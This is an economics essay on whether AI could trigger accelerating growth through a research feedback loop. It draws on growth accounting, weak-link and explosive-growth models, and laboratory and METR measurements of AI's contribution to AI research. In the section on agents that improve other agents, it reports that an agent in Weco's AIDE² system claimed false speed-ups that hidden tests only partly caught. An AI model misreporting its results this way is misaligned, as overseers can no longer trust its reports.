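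Growth accounting can also understate technology's contribution. Better technology makes it worthwhile to buy more equipment, and the method credits the output from that equipment to capital. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of income, technology that improves by 1 percent a year eventually raises output per hour by 1.5 percent a year, and growth accounting attributes half a percentage point of that to capital. The method also doesn't explain why technology improved, so it can't distinguish a feedback loop from an ever larger number of researchers.

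### Computers in the growth figures

In 1987 Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In growth accounting, computers can raise output per hour in two ways. Chip and computer makers become more efficient, which raises total factor productivity, and other firms buy the cheaper machines, which adds to capital. For example, if information technology earns 5 percent of national income and the amount in use grows by 20 percent a year, the purchases alone add one percentage point to annual growth.

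Information technology's effect on productivity became visible in the late 1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, calculated in 2000 that growth in output per hour had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and attributed about two thirds of the rise to making and using information technology. Dale Jorgenson traced the change to semiconductors, whose makers began around 1995 to release a new generation every two years instead of every three. In a later study with Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, he credited information technology with 43 percent of the growth in output per hour between 1973 and 1995, 59 percent between 1995 and 2000, and 38 percent between 2000 and 2006.

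The boost did not last. David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel asked in 2013 whether the information technology revolution was over, and found that its contribution had fallen back to slightly below its earlier level:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Part due to information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6% | 0.6 |

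They thought chips were still improving quickly and that official price statistics missed some of the progress, so they did not rule out another upturn. But output per hour grew only about 1.5 percent a year through the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress in chips feeds back into chip research by making the country richer. Nordhaus found that computing power per dollar grew by 84 percent a year between 1995 and 2006, or 61 percent as a continuous rate. If that progress caused the entire contribution of 1.5 points, each one percent improvement in computing raised output by about 0.025 percent. If the country spends a constant share of its output on chip research, that research also rises by 0.025 percent. At the historical return of about five, chips then improve by a further 0.12 percent, whereas a self-sustaining loop would need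 a full one percent.

Even in computing's best decade, this route was about an eighth as strong as it would have to be. The estimate is generous because it credits chips with gains that came partly from software and communications equipment. But chip companies' revenue grew faster than the economy, so they could spend a growing share of national output on research. That is a reason to expect a stronger loop inside a fast-growing AI company than in a whole country.

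### The steady 2 percent

US income per person has grown by an average of about 2 percent a year since 1870, an almost twentyfold increase over 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) treats this steadiness as the main historical reason to doubt that AI will speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a passage from the published essay in which he observes that many inventions of the period also automated part of research, through better scientific tools. Yet apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

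Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that research effort across the US economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, which makes the puzzle greater. If economic growth were proportional to research effort, a 2 percent rate would have become 46 percent.

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) explained that a million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same new idea. Long-run income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people look for them. Because ideas also get harder to find, steady growth requires ever more researchers. On this view, electricity, transistors and the internet may each have prevented the slowdown that would have followed if the economy had been left with only the previous big idea.

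In a 2002 study of US growth between 1950 and 1993, Jones attributed roughly 80 percent of the growth in output per worker to rising education and a rising share of people working in research. Neither can increase forever, since people can't spend their whole lives in school and the share of researchers can't exceed 100 percent. He attributed most of the rest to population growth. The steady 2 percent growth therefore came largely from increases in inputs that technology did not supply, so it is weak evidence of how fast an economy would grow if its technology could supply the researchers.

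### Weak links

Jones also attributes the modest effects of enormous progress in computing to the work that people still have to do. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

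Economists call such hard-to-replace tasks weak links. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*. One brittle seal failed and destroyed the shuttle, however good its other parts were. This is the shoe workshop's bottleneck problem applied to an entire economy, and it depends on the same elasticity of substitution, σ.

Suppose that AI performs some set of tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and that those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. If nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that output is multiplied by

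(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. All cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for perhaps a third. Free and unlimited supplies of either would raise GDP by the following amounts:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
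| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, so they estimate that completely automating thinking would raise output by less than a fifth. That seems remarkably small, partly because they assume that nothing else changes. The people whose cognitive work AI takes over disappear from production. If they instead moved to the remaining human work and doubled the labour available there, the same model and σ would give a rise of about 48 percent. The calculation also leaves out any new ideas the AI might have, which is where a feedback loop would begin.

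Machines' share of income can also fall as they get better and cheaper. Jones said in his San Francisco talk that the share of GDP paid to computers rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent during the 1990s, then fell from 3 to 2 percent over the following 25 years. The number of computers rose steeply, but their price fell faster. One would expect this if σ is below 1, because spending then shifts towards whatever remains scarce.

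### What past automation contributed

In Jones and Tonetti's history, replacing a worker with a machine produces almost no gain when it happens. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so if both cost $10 per task, the switch saves nothing that day. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people do. If the machine's cost falls by 3.6 percent a year relative to the worker's, the same task costs less than $5 after twenty years.

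Measured total factor productivity in US private business has grown by 1.2 percent a year since 1950. Jones and Tonetti arrived at the figure of 3.6 percent by splitting this growth into two parts. Capital earned an average of 35 percent of income, so machines' faster improvement contributed 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points a year. Everything else, including people getting better at their tasks, contributed about −0.1 points.

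They then estimated that at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but firms had never used them for tasks that people still did by hand in 1950. When machines keep improving at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks eventually become so cheap that further improvement hardly matters. Economies grew by extending automation to new tasks, as chip designers did when they automated drawing, then simulation, then logic synthesis.

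The 87 percent estimate is much less certain than it looks. No statistical agency records the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research list the tasks in each industry and judge when firms automated them. This gave a share of 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percent a year to 0.1 percent, and the result almost disappears. The lost growth is 57 percent with a σ of 0.1 and an implausible 134 percent with a σ of 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950. When they presented an earlier version in February 2026, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

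### Projections from the weak-link model

In Jones and Tonetti's model of future growth, machines automate research as well as production. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. They call this a flywheel. It is the same feedback loop as in the growth models, with weak links added.

In the cautious scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the fast scenario, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

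These estimates changed considerably within a few months. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (February 2026), the gain in the cautious scenario was 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. In Jones's May slides, growth in the fast scenario was 13 percent in 2040, up from 9.6 percent in the March draft. Both scenarios are better treated as illustrations than forecasts. The fast one starts with growth of over 4 percent a year, twice the actual US rate.

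The two scenarios look very different, but the cautious one is close to the threshold too. The model's measure of the loop's strength, Φ, combines how well research produces ideas with how much those ideas improve machines and workers. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. It is 2.06 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the cautious one. Below the threshold, if population grows at a rate n, income per person eventually grows at

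Φn / (1 − Φ)

With population growth (n) at 1 percent, as the model assumes, economic growth in the cautious scenario would eventually reach about 19 percent a year, though not for a very long time. If population stopped growing, the formula gives an eventual growth rate of zero. If the loop were only about 5 percent stronger, growth would explode. The uncertainty in the data behind the scenario's Φ of 0.95 is easily large enough to allow a loop that strong, so confidence in the cautious scenario has to come from the slowness of the transition.

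Critics think the transition will be faster. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to one of Jones's talks, Bayesian Investor predicts that automation will arrive earlier than Jones considers possible, raising growth to at least 30 percent a year by 2040. This disagreement is about the next fifteen years of AI, so data on tractors and spreadsheets can't resolve it. Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published Jones's essay, points to further limits that better AI would not remove, such as land, natural resources and the pace of political change.

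Jones said in 2025 that a career spent on his 2 percent chart had biased him towards pessimism, but that he expected AI to change the economy profoundly over 25 years, if not over five.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) searched existing US data for early signs of a singularity rather than projecting growth. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply.

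His tests come from a model in which growth can accelerate without a feedback loop in research. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a typical simulation keeps the number of workers constant, improves capital by 10 percent a year and sets the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital at 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, cheap computing can replace people without limit. Capital gradually takes over production and earns most of the income, and growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

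An economy on this path should show six signs:

| Expected sign | US data |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It slowed down |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed down |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an accelerating rate | No acceleration |
| The stock of capital rises quickly relative to output | It did not |
| Capital earns a growing share of income | Yes, but the rise was modest |
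| Computers and software become a growing share of capital | Yes, but from a low level |

Four of the six predictions failed, and the other two gave little support for a singularity soon. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reported, from an earlier version of the study, that information assets were still only 6 or 7 percent of all capital. Both of the remaining indicators were increasing so slowly that they implied a singularity was many decades away. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

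Nordhaus intended the tests to be ones that economists could update, but no one seems to have published a complete update since the boom in AI investment began. In Jones's figures, computers' share of GDP has fallen, which is evidence against the assumption that σ is above 1. But σ might be higher for AI than it was for computers if AI replaces people in many more tasks.

The tests are better at showing that an explosion is not already under way than at giving early warning of one. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious scenario, the economy grows at almost the same rate for 75 years whether it will eventually explode or 3 percent of tasks will always need people, so national statistics from those decades could not distinguish the two cases.

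### The long acceleration of population

Growth has been steady at 2 percent only for the last 150 years. Before that, world population took less and less time to double. Kremer's "Population Growth and Technological Change" (1993) explains this with the same premise Jones uses, that more people produce more ideas.

Let P be population, A technology, and α a number between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so output rises less than in proportion to the number of people:

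Y = A × P^α

For most of history, Kremer assumed, people had more children whenever income rose above subsistence, which brought income per person back down. If Y/P stays constant, population must rise with technology, as A^(1/(1−α)). If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by some percentage, then technology grows at a rate proportional to P. Population therefore does too:

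dP/dt = c × P²

Its solution, P = 1/(c(t* − t)), is the same curve that Yudkowsky found for uploaded engineers. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and population becomes infinite at t*. If the first doubling takes 1,100 years, the next four should take 550, 275, 138 and 69 years. They actually took about 660, 140, 60 and 40, so population growth accelerated, though more abruptly than the formula predicts.

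Kremer also used a natural experiment that began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. The ranking fits his model well, but it includes only five places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

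Such curves can fail badly when the conditions behind them change. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to population data and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. They were partly joking about the date. Their formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was under 8 billion.

In 2020, David Roodman applied a more sophisticated version to about 12,000 years of data on total world output, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His model included random shocks whose effects carried over from one century to the next. In his simulations, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman did not believe output could become infinite, and he noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. He took the result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods. When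 he added natural resources that growth could use up, the model could also produce a collapse.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objected in the same year that the older data can't support such a precise curve. Most population figures from before about 1500 are informed guesses. Published estimates for the year 1 run from about 170 million to 400 million. If population then reached 450 million in 1500, its average growth rate was either 0.065 percent or 0.008 percent a year, an eightfold difference in the rate the model is meant to explain. Some historians also filled gaps by assuming smooth growth, so the fit of a smooth curve may reflect that assumption rather than how population actually grew.

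Garfinkel argued that a few separate jumps fit the historical record of growth about as well as continuous acceleration does, though he did not deny that growth was much faster after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson had described growth as a series of jumps in 2000, with hunting, farming and industry as successive periods of exponential growth, each about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the data on computing.

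Whether growth accelerated continuously or in separate jumps affects what the history implies about AI. Continuous acceleration would support the view that a feedback loop between ideas and population drove growth for thousands of years and could resume if something substituted for population growth. Separate jumps would show that growth rates can rise dramatically and need not stay near 2 percent, but they would provide much less evidence about the cause or timing of the next jump.

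### Falling birth rates and AI workers

As richer families had fewer children, world population growth fell from a peak of a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s to below 1 percent today. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline.

In Jones's model this eventually matters a great deal. Suppose that the research workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, beginning now, and that technology follows the economy-wide estimates of 1.65 percent initial growth and a β of 3.1. The total research that people ever do from now on is then equal to 100 years of work at the present level. Solving the growth equation gives a ceiling:

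(1 + 3.1 × 0.0165 × 100)^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.8

Technology would never become more than about 80 percent better than it is today. A growing share of people in research could postpone the decline in the research workforce, but not indefinitely.

AI could restore the link from output to researchers, because an economy can build more AI workers out of its own output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this case in a 2023 review of arguments about explosive growth, which they defined as growth about ten times as fast as today's. Suppose that AI and robots can do all human work. Let N be the total quantity of machines, including machine workers, and let the economy reinvest a share k of its output:

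Y = A × N

dN/dt = kAN

The stock of machines, N, grows at the rate kA, where k is the share of output reinvested and A is the level of technology. If technology does not improve, N grows exponentially at a constant rate. If k is 20 percent and A is 1, N grows by 20 percent a year, ignoring wear. If research raises A to 1.5, N grows by 30 percent a year. Any continuing improvement in technology therefore makes growth accelerate.

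The argument does not need the low β of the chip industry. A high β slows technology down, but the number of machine workers keeps growing even while A stands still. Today's human workforce cannot grow this way, because doubling a country's factories does not double its population. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that machines can replace people throughout the economy, which weak links call into question.

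Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but wrote that high confidence in it was not justified. Regulation and physical bottlenecks remained among their largest uncertainties. Governments could restrict AI labour well before it replaced everyone, and factories, power plants and mines take time to build even if labour costs nothing.

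Human preferences may be harder to get around than physical bottlenecks. Jones gives the example of chess, which is more popular than ever although a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. If people insist on human athletes, musicians or carers, those services will stay scarce no matter how good machines become. That would limit measured GDP growth, but it would not necessarily slow research, since few people care whether a human designed their computer's processor.

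### Karpathy's argument

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP and could not find them. He explained that each technology spread slowly and its effects blended into the same exponential curve, and he expects the same of AI. In his view, people have been automating work for centuries, including with compilers and search engines, so an intelligence explosion has already been going on for a long time and looks like growth of about 2 percent a year.

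Patel replied that earlier technologies made workers more productive, whereas AI could replace the workers themselves. If a company can add capable workers by buying more chips, the size of the human workforce stops being a limit. He also pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did raise the growth rate, from a small fraction of a percent to around 2 percent. Karpathy answered that this change was gradual, and that expecting a sudden jump means assuming a machine that can do anything as soon as someone switches it on.

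Karpathy is right that computers did not permanently change the long-run trend in GDP, but economists did find an effect when they separated GDP into its components. Information technology supplied about half of the growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2004, when output per hour grew roughly twice as fast as it did before or after. A widely used technology can therefore raise growth for a time without visibly changing a 150-year average.

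A smooth curve also doesn't show that the process behind it will stay the same. Jones attributes the steady 2 percent growth to continuing increases in the number of researchers and their education. AI would continue that pattern if it only replaced the growth in human researchers that falling birth rates are about to remove. Growth could accelerate if AI researchers far outnumbered the people they replaced and the remaining human tasks did not hold them back. Slow adoption might spread the change over decades, as it did with electricity. But research laboratories adopt some technologies long before the rest of the economy does, so the effect would appear in GDP relatively late.

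## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

Much of the work in an AI laboratory is programming, which AI models do well. Some laboratories have published figures on how much of their work AI now does, and economists have combined these figures with data on staff and computing power to estimate how strong the feedback loop is.

Anthropic's AI system, Claude, writes most of the company's new code, so a feedback loop clearly exists. It is much harder to say how strong the loop is, what might limit it, and how much recent progress came from hiring and spending instead.

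### Growth in staff, computing power and algorithms

AI companies have increased their research inputs far faster than chip makers did. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing used to train a model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

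Algorithms have also improved quickly. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. In 2024, Anson Ho and co-authors published an estimate that it triples every year. At that rate, a result that took 900 chips one year would take 300 the next and 100 the year after.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research (r) by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They count human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for running AI systems that do research, each in proportion to its share of spending. Nobody outside the laboratories knows these shares. But staff and experimental computing both grow about threefold a year, so they give the same total whatever their weights. The economists assume that running AI researchers was still too small an expense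 to matter, which gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The table compares this with the estimate for chips, using continuous growth rates.

| | Chips, 1971–2014 | AI algorithms, early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the technology per year | 35% | 110% |
| Growth of research effort per year | 7% | 110% |
| Return to research (r) | about 5 | about 1 |

Algorithms improved about three times as fast as chips, but research effort on algorithms grew about 16 times as fast as research effort on chips. If AI laboratories held their research effort constant for five years, and λ is 1, algorithmic efficiency would rise 6.5-fold instead of 243-fold, which is about a third as many doublings. Chip makers that held their effort constant would still have achieved almost half as many doublings as they did, even over 43 years.

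Hiring can't continue at this pace for long. A company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would need about 300 million people after ten years. Progress in algorithms will therefore probably slow unless AI systems do the work of the additional researchers companies can no longer hire.

The estimate of 1 for r is imprecise. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The staff data include employees who aren't researchers and, like the chip data, leave out universities, whose research probably grew more slowly. If the relevant research effort grew by only 50 percent a year, r would be 2.7. But effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

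### Chess programs and other software

Better data exist for chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers publish how much playing strength each version gained and how much the program gains from extra computing time. Combining the two shows how much computing each improvement is worth, with 100 Elo points corresponding to a doubling of efficiency. The paper measures research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completed each day.

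Estimates from 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024 put λ at 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31 percent faster. They put β at 0.48, which means that doubling the chess program's efficiency makes further progress about 28 percent slower. The estimated return to research is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If a better chess program could supply its own research effort, the growth rate would fall by about 6 percent with each doubling of efficiency. This is very close to constant exponential growth, and the standard error is large enough that growth could instead accelerate slightly.

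For four other kinds of software (image recognition, logic solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning), they had only an average rate of progress and a count of researchers who published on it. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all four, but none was significantly above 1. They trust the chess result more. The measures also differ in what they imply for a feedback loop. The image recognition data, for example, measure how efficiently one can train a system, not how many copies one can run.

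Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed the US economy-wide data behind the β estimate of 3.1. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily between 1948 and 2014 that the 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The data are even consistent with research effort having had no effect on productivity. The same problem arises for AI if algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily.

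Better hardware may also explain part of the progress in software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster computers let people try more complex algorithms. If so, an r above 1 for software would overstate how much software could improve with a fixed supply of chips.

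### Trials and surveys

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. The programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

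The result is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. But the programmers misjudged their own speed, which is a good reason to be cautious about later surveys. A repeat of the experiment was hard to interpret because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times from the AI tools of early 2026.

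In July 2026, METR tried a different kind of measurement, based on a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1 percent gain costs about $2,500 of human labour. An AI agent found improvements more cheaply at first, but its progress had almost stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where agents quickly take the ones within reach. The evidence comes from a single run of the agent, but it suggests that paying for more AI research of the same quality brings rapidly diminishing returns.

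### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed figures on AI research come from the laboratories themselves. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported these changes:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code added per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) |
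| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Claude's speed-up of a small AI training program | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

No outsider has checked these numbers, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released them. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines regardless of quality. The 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program was and doesn't carry over to real training. Still, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast, so the test shows that Claude has become very good at well-defined optimisation. An agent did less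 well in the NanoGPT contest, possibly because people had already found many of the easy improvements.

Anthropic tested Claude's choice of next steps by selecting 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asking Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. Claude's judgement has improved, but these results don't show that it is better than a researcher's overall.

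In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

In one project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Claude-based agents did almost all of the research. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

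This activity has created new bottlenecks at Anthropic. Engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and staff have more project ideas than the company can pursue. Similarly, verification became the slowest part of chip design after engineers adopted logic synthesis.

OpenAI has published less detail. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" as planned, and that its next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also scores its models on their ability to contribute to AI research, for example by debugging research systems and improving training methods. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent, up from 41.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But as 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out, OpenAI has not published the full set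 of tasks or their weights, so outsiders can't tell from the scores how much faster research goes.

### Agents that improve other agents

A feedback loop gets stronger if each improved system is also better at making the next improvement. The start-up Weco tested part of this with AIDE², in which one AI agent rewrites the code of another. Over eight days without human help, the system produced seven successive improvements, and the final agent beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. The improved agent also did better on tasks it had not seen before.

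This is a real gain, but Weco did not show that the improved agent was better at improving agents. The system could be like a compiler that benefits from a new optimisation without becoming better at inventing the next one. The agent also reported some false speed-ups, which hidden tests reduced but did not eliminate. A wider survey, Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet shown reliable acceleration.

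### The threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use such evidence to test whether the loop can sustain acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. One point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

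Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × u × s > 1

Here, r is the return to research, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The last factor, s, is the number of points a model gains when its training compute increases by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms). In the data, s is about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. The economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

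With r equal to 1, u must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point must make research more than about 15 percent more productive. At that threshold, a laboratory that gains one point increases its research effort by 15 percent. Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 15 percent too, and the next model gains 0.15 × 6.5, or about one more point.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assumed that AI had provided no benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold increase over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point. An extra point then leads to only 0.56 points in the next round, 0.32 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first.

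A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. If outside research effort and training computing keep growing at a steady rate, and r is 1, a loop of strength Φ eventually makes capability grow 1/(1 − Φ) times as fast as it would without the loop. The table gives this multiple for different increases in research effort over the 16 points.

| Increase in research effort | Increase per point | Strength of the loop (Φ) | Eventual pace of progress |
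|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 8 times | 13% | 0.84 | 6.4 times |
| 12 times | 15% | 1 | rises without limit |

The range in METR's survey corresponds to the top two rows if the whole gain came from the same 16 points. The fourfold estimate is probably too high even if the staff judged their own output correctly, because research also needs computing for experiments. If people's work has a weight of one third in a Cobb-Douglas function for research effort, quadrupling it raises total effort by a factor of 1.6. The increase per point is then 3 percent, and the strength of the loop is about 0.19.

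Research budgets offer another way to estimate u. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the research budget indicates how much research would grow if that input grew by 1 percent. Older estimates suggest that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher. If running these copies takes up 10 percent of the research budget, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. Even at the upper estimate, they would have to take up half the budget for one point to add 15 percent. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows only that the corresponding share of its research computing was at most 1 percent six months earlier.

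The threshold depends on r, so it is just as uncertain. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Required increase per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training of small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
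| 3 times (the figure in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that AI is still below the threshold therefore depends on which published estimate is used, and the estimates differ widely. That conclusion looks more plausible if the fourfold gain is exaggerated, but nobody has measured by how much.

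The factor s has the best data of the three. The value of r relies on guesses about how laboratories divide their spending, and the value of u relies on what employees believe about their own productivity. In a note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say its most uncertain part is the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress. They and their co-authors also expect u to change. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the value of the latest point.

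### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week assessment of Anthropic, based on confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, the assessment found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but emphasised that this figure was uncertain. It also concluded that AI could not yet make very large contributions to the essential stages of training on its own.

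These data are better than a survey of employees because METR looked at the models that the research produced. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simple model above, a loop with a strength of about 0.4 would eventually produce that speedup. That strength is between the 0.19 and 0.56 that follow from the fourfold estimate. The loop could be stronger if its effect is still building up, since improvements take time to feed back into research.

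The acceleration does not prove that there is a self-sustaining loop, because Anthropic's staff and computing power also kept growing. The same caveat applies to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which Anthropic also cites and which used to double every seven months but now doubles roughly every four.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Automated AI researchers could become very numerous, but they would still need chips to test their ideas. If good ideas can make up for a shortage of experiments, the self-improvement loop may keep getting stronger. Otherwise, computing power would limit it, as the need for physical experiments has limited how far better design software can improve chips.

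Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well computing and labor can replace each other. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this response indicates the elasticity of substitution, σ.

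Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ, which measures how easily thinking and computing can replace each other in AI research, depends on how they measured computing. When they used the total computing available for research, they got 2.58, which means that the two replace each other easily. When they used the number of experiments that a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither can replace the other. The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the largest models grew, so a full-sized experiment became more expensive even relative to wages.

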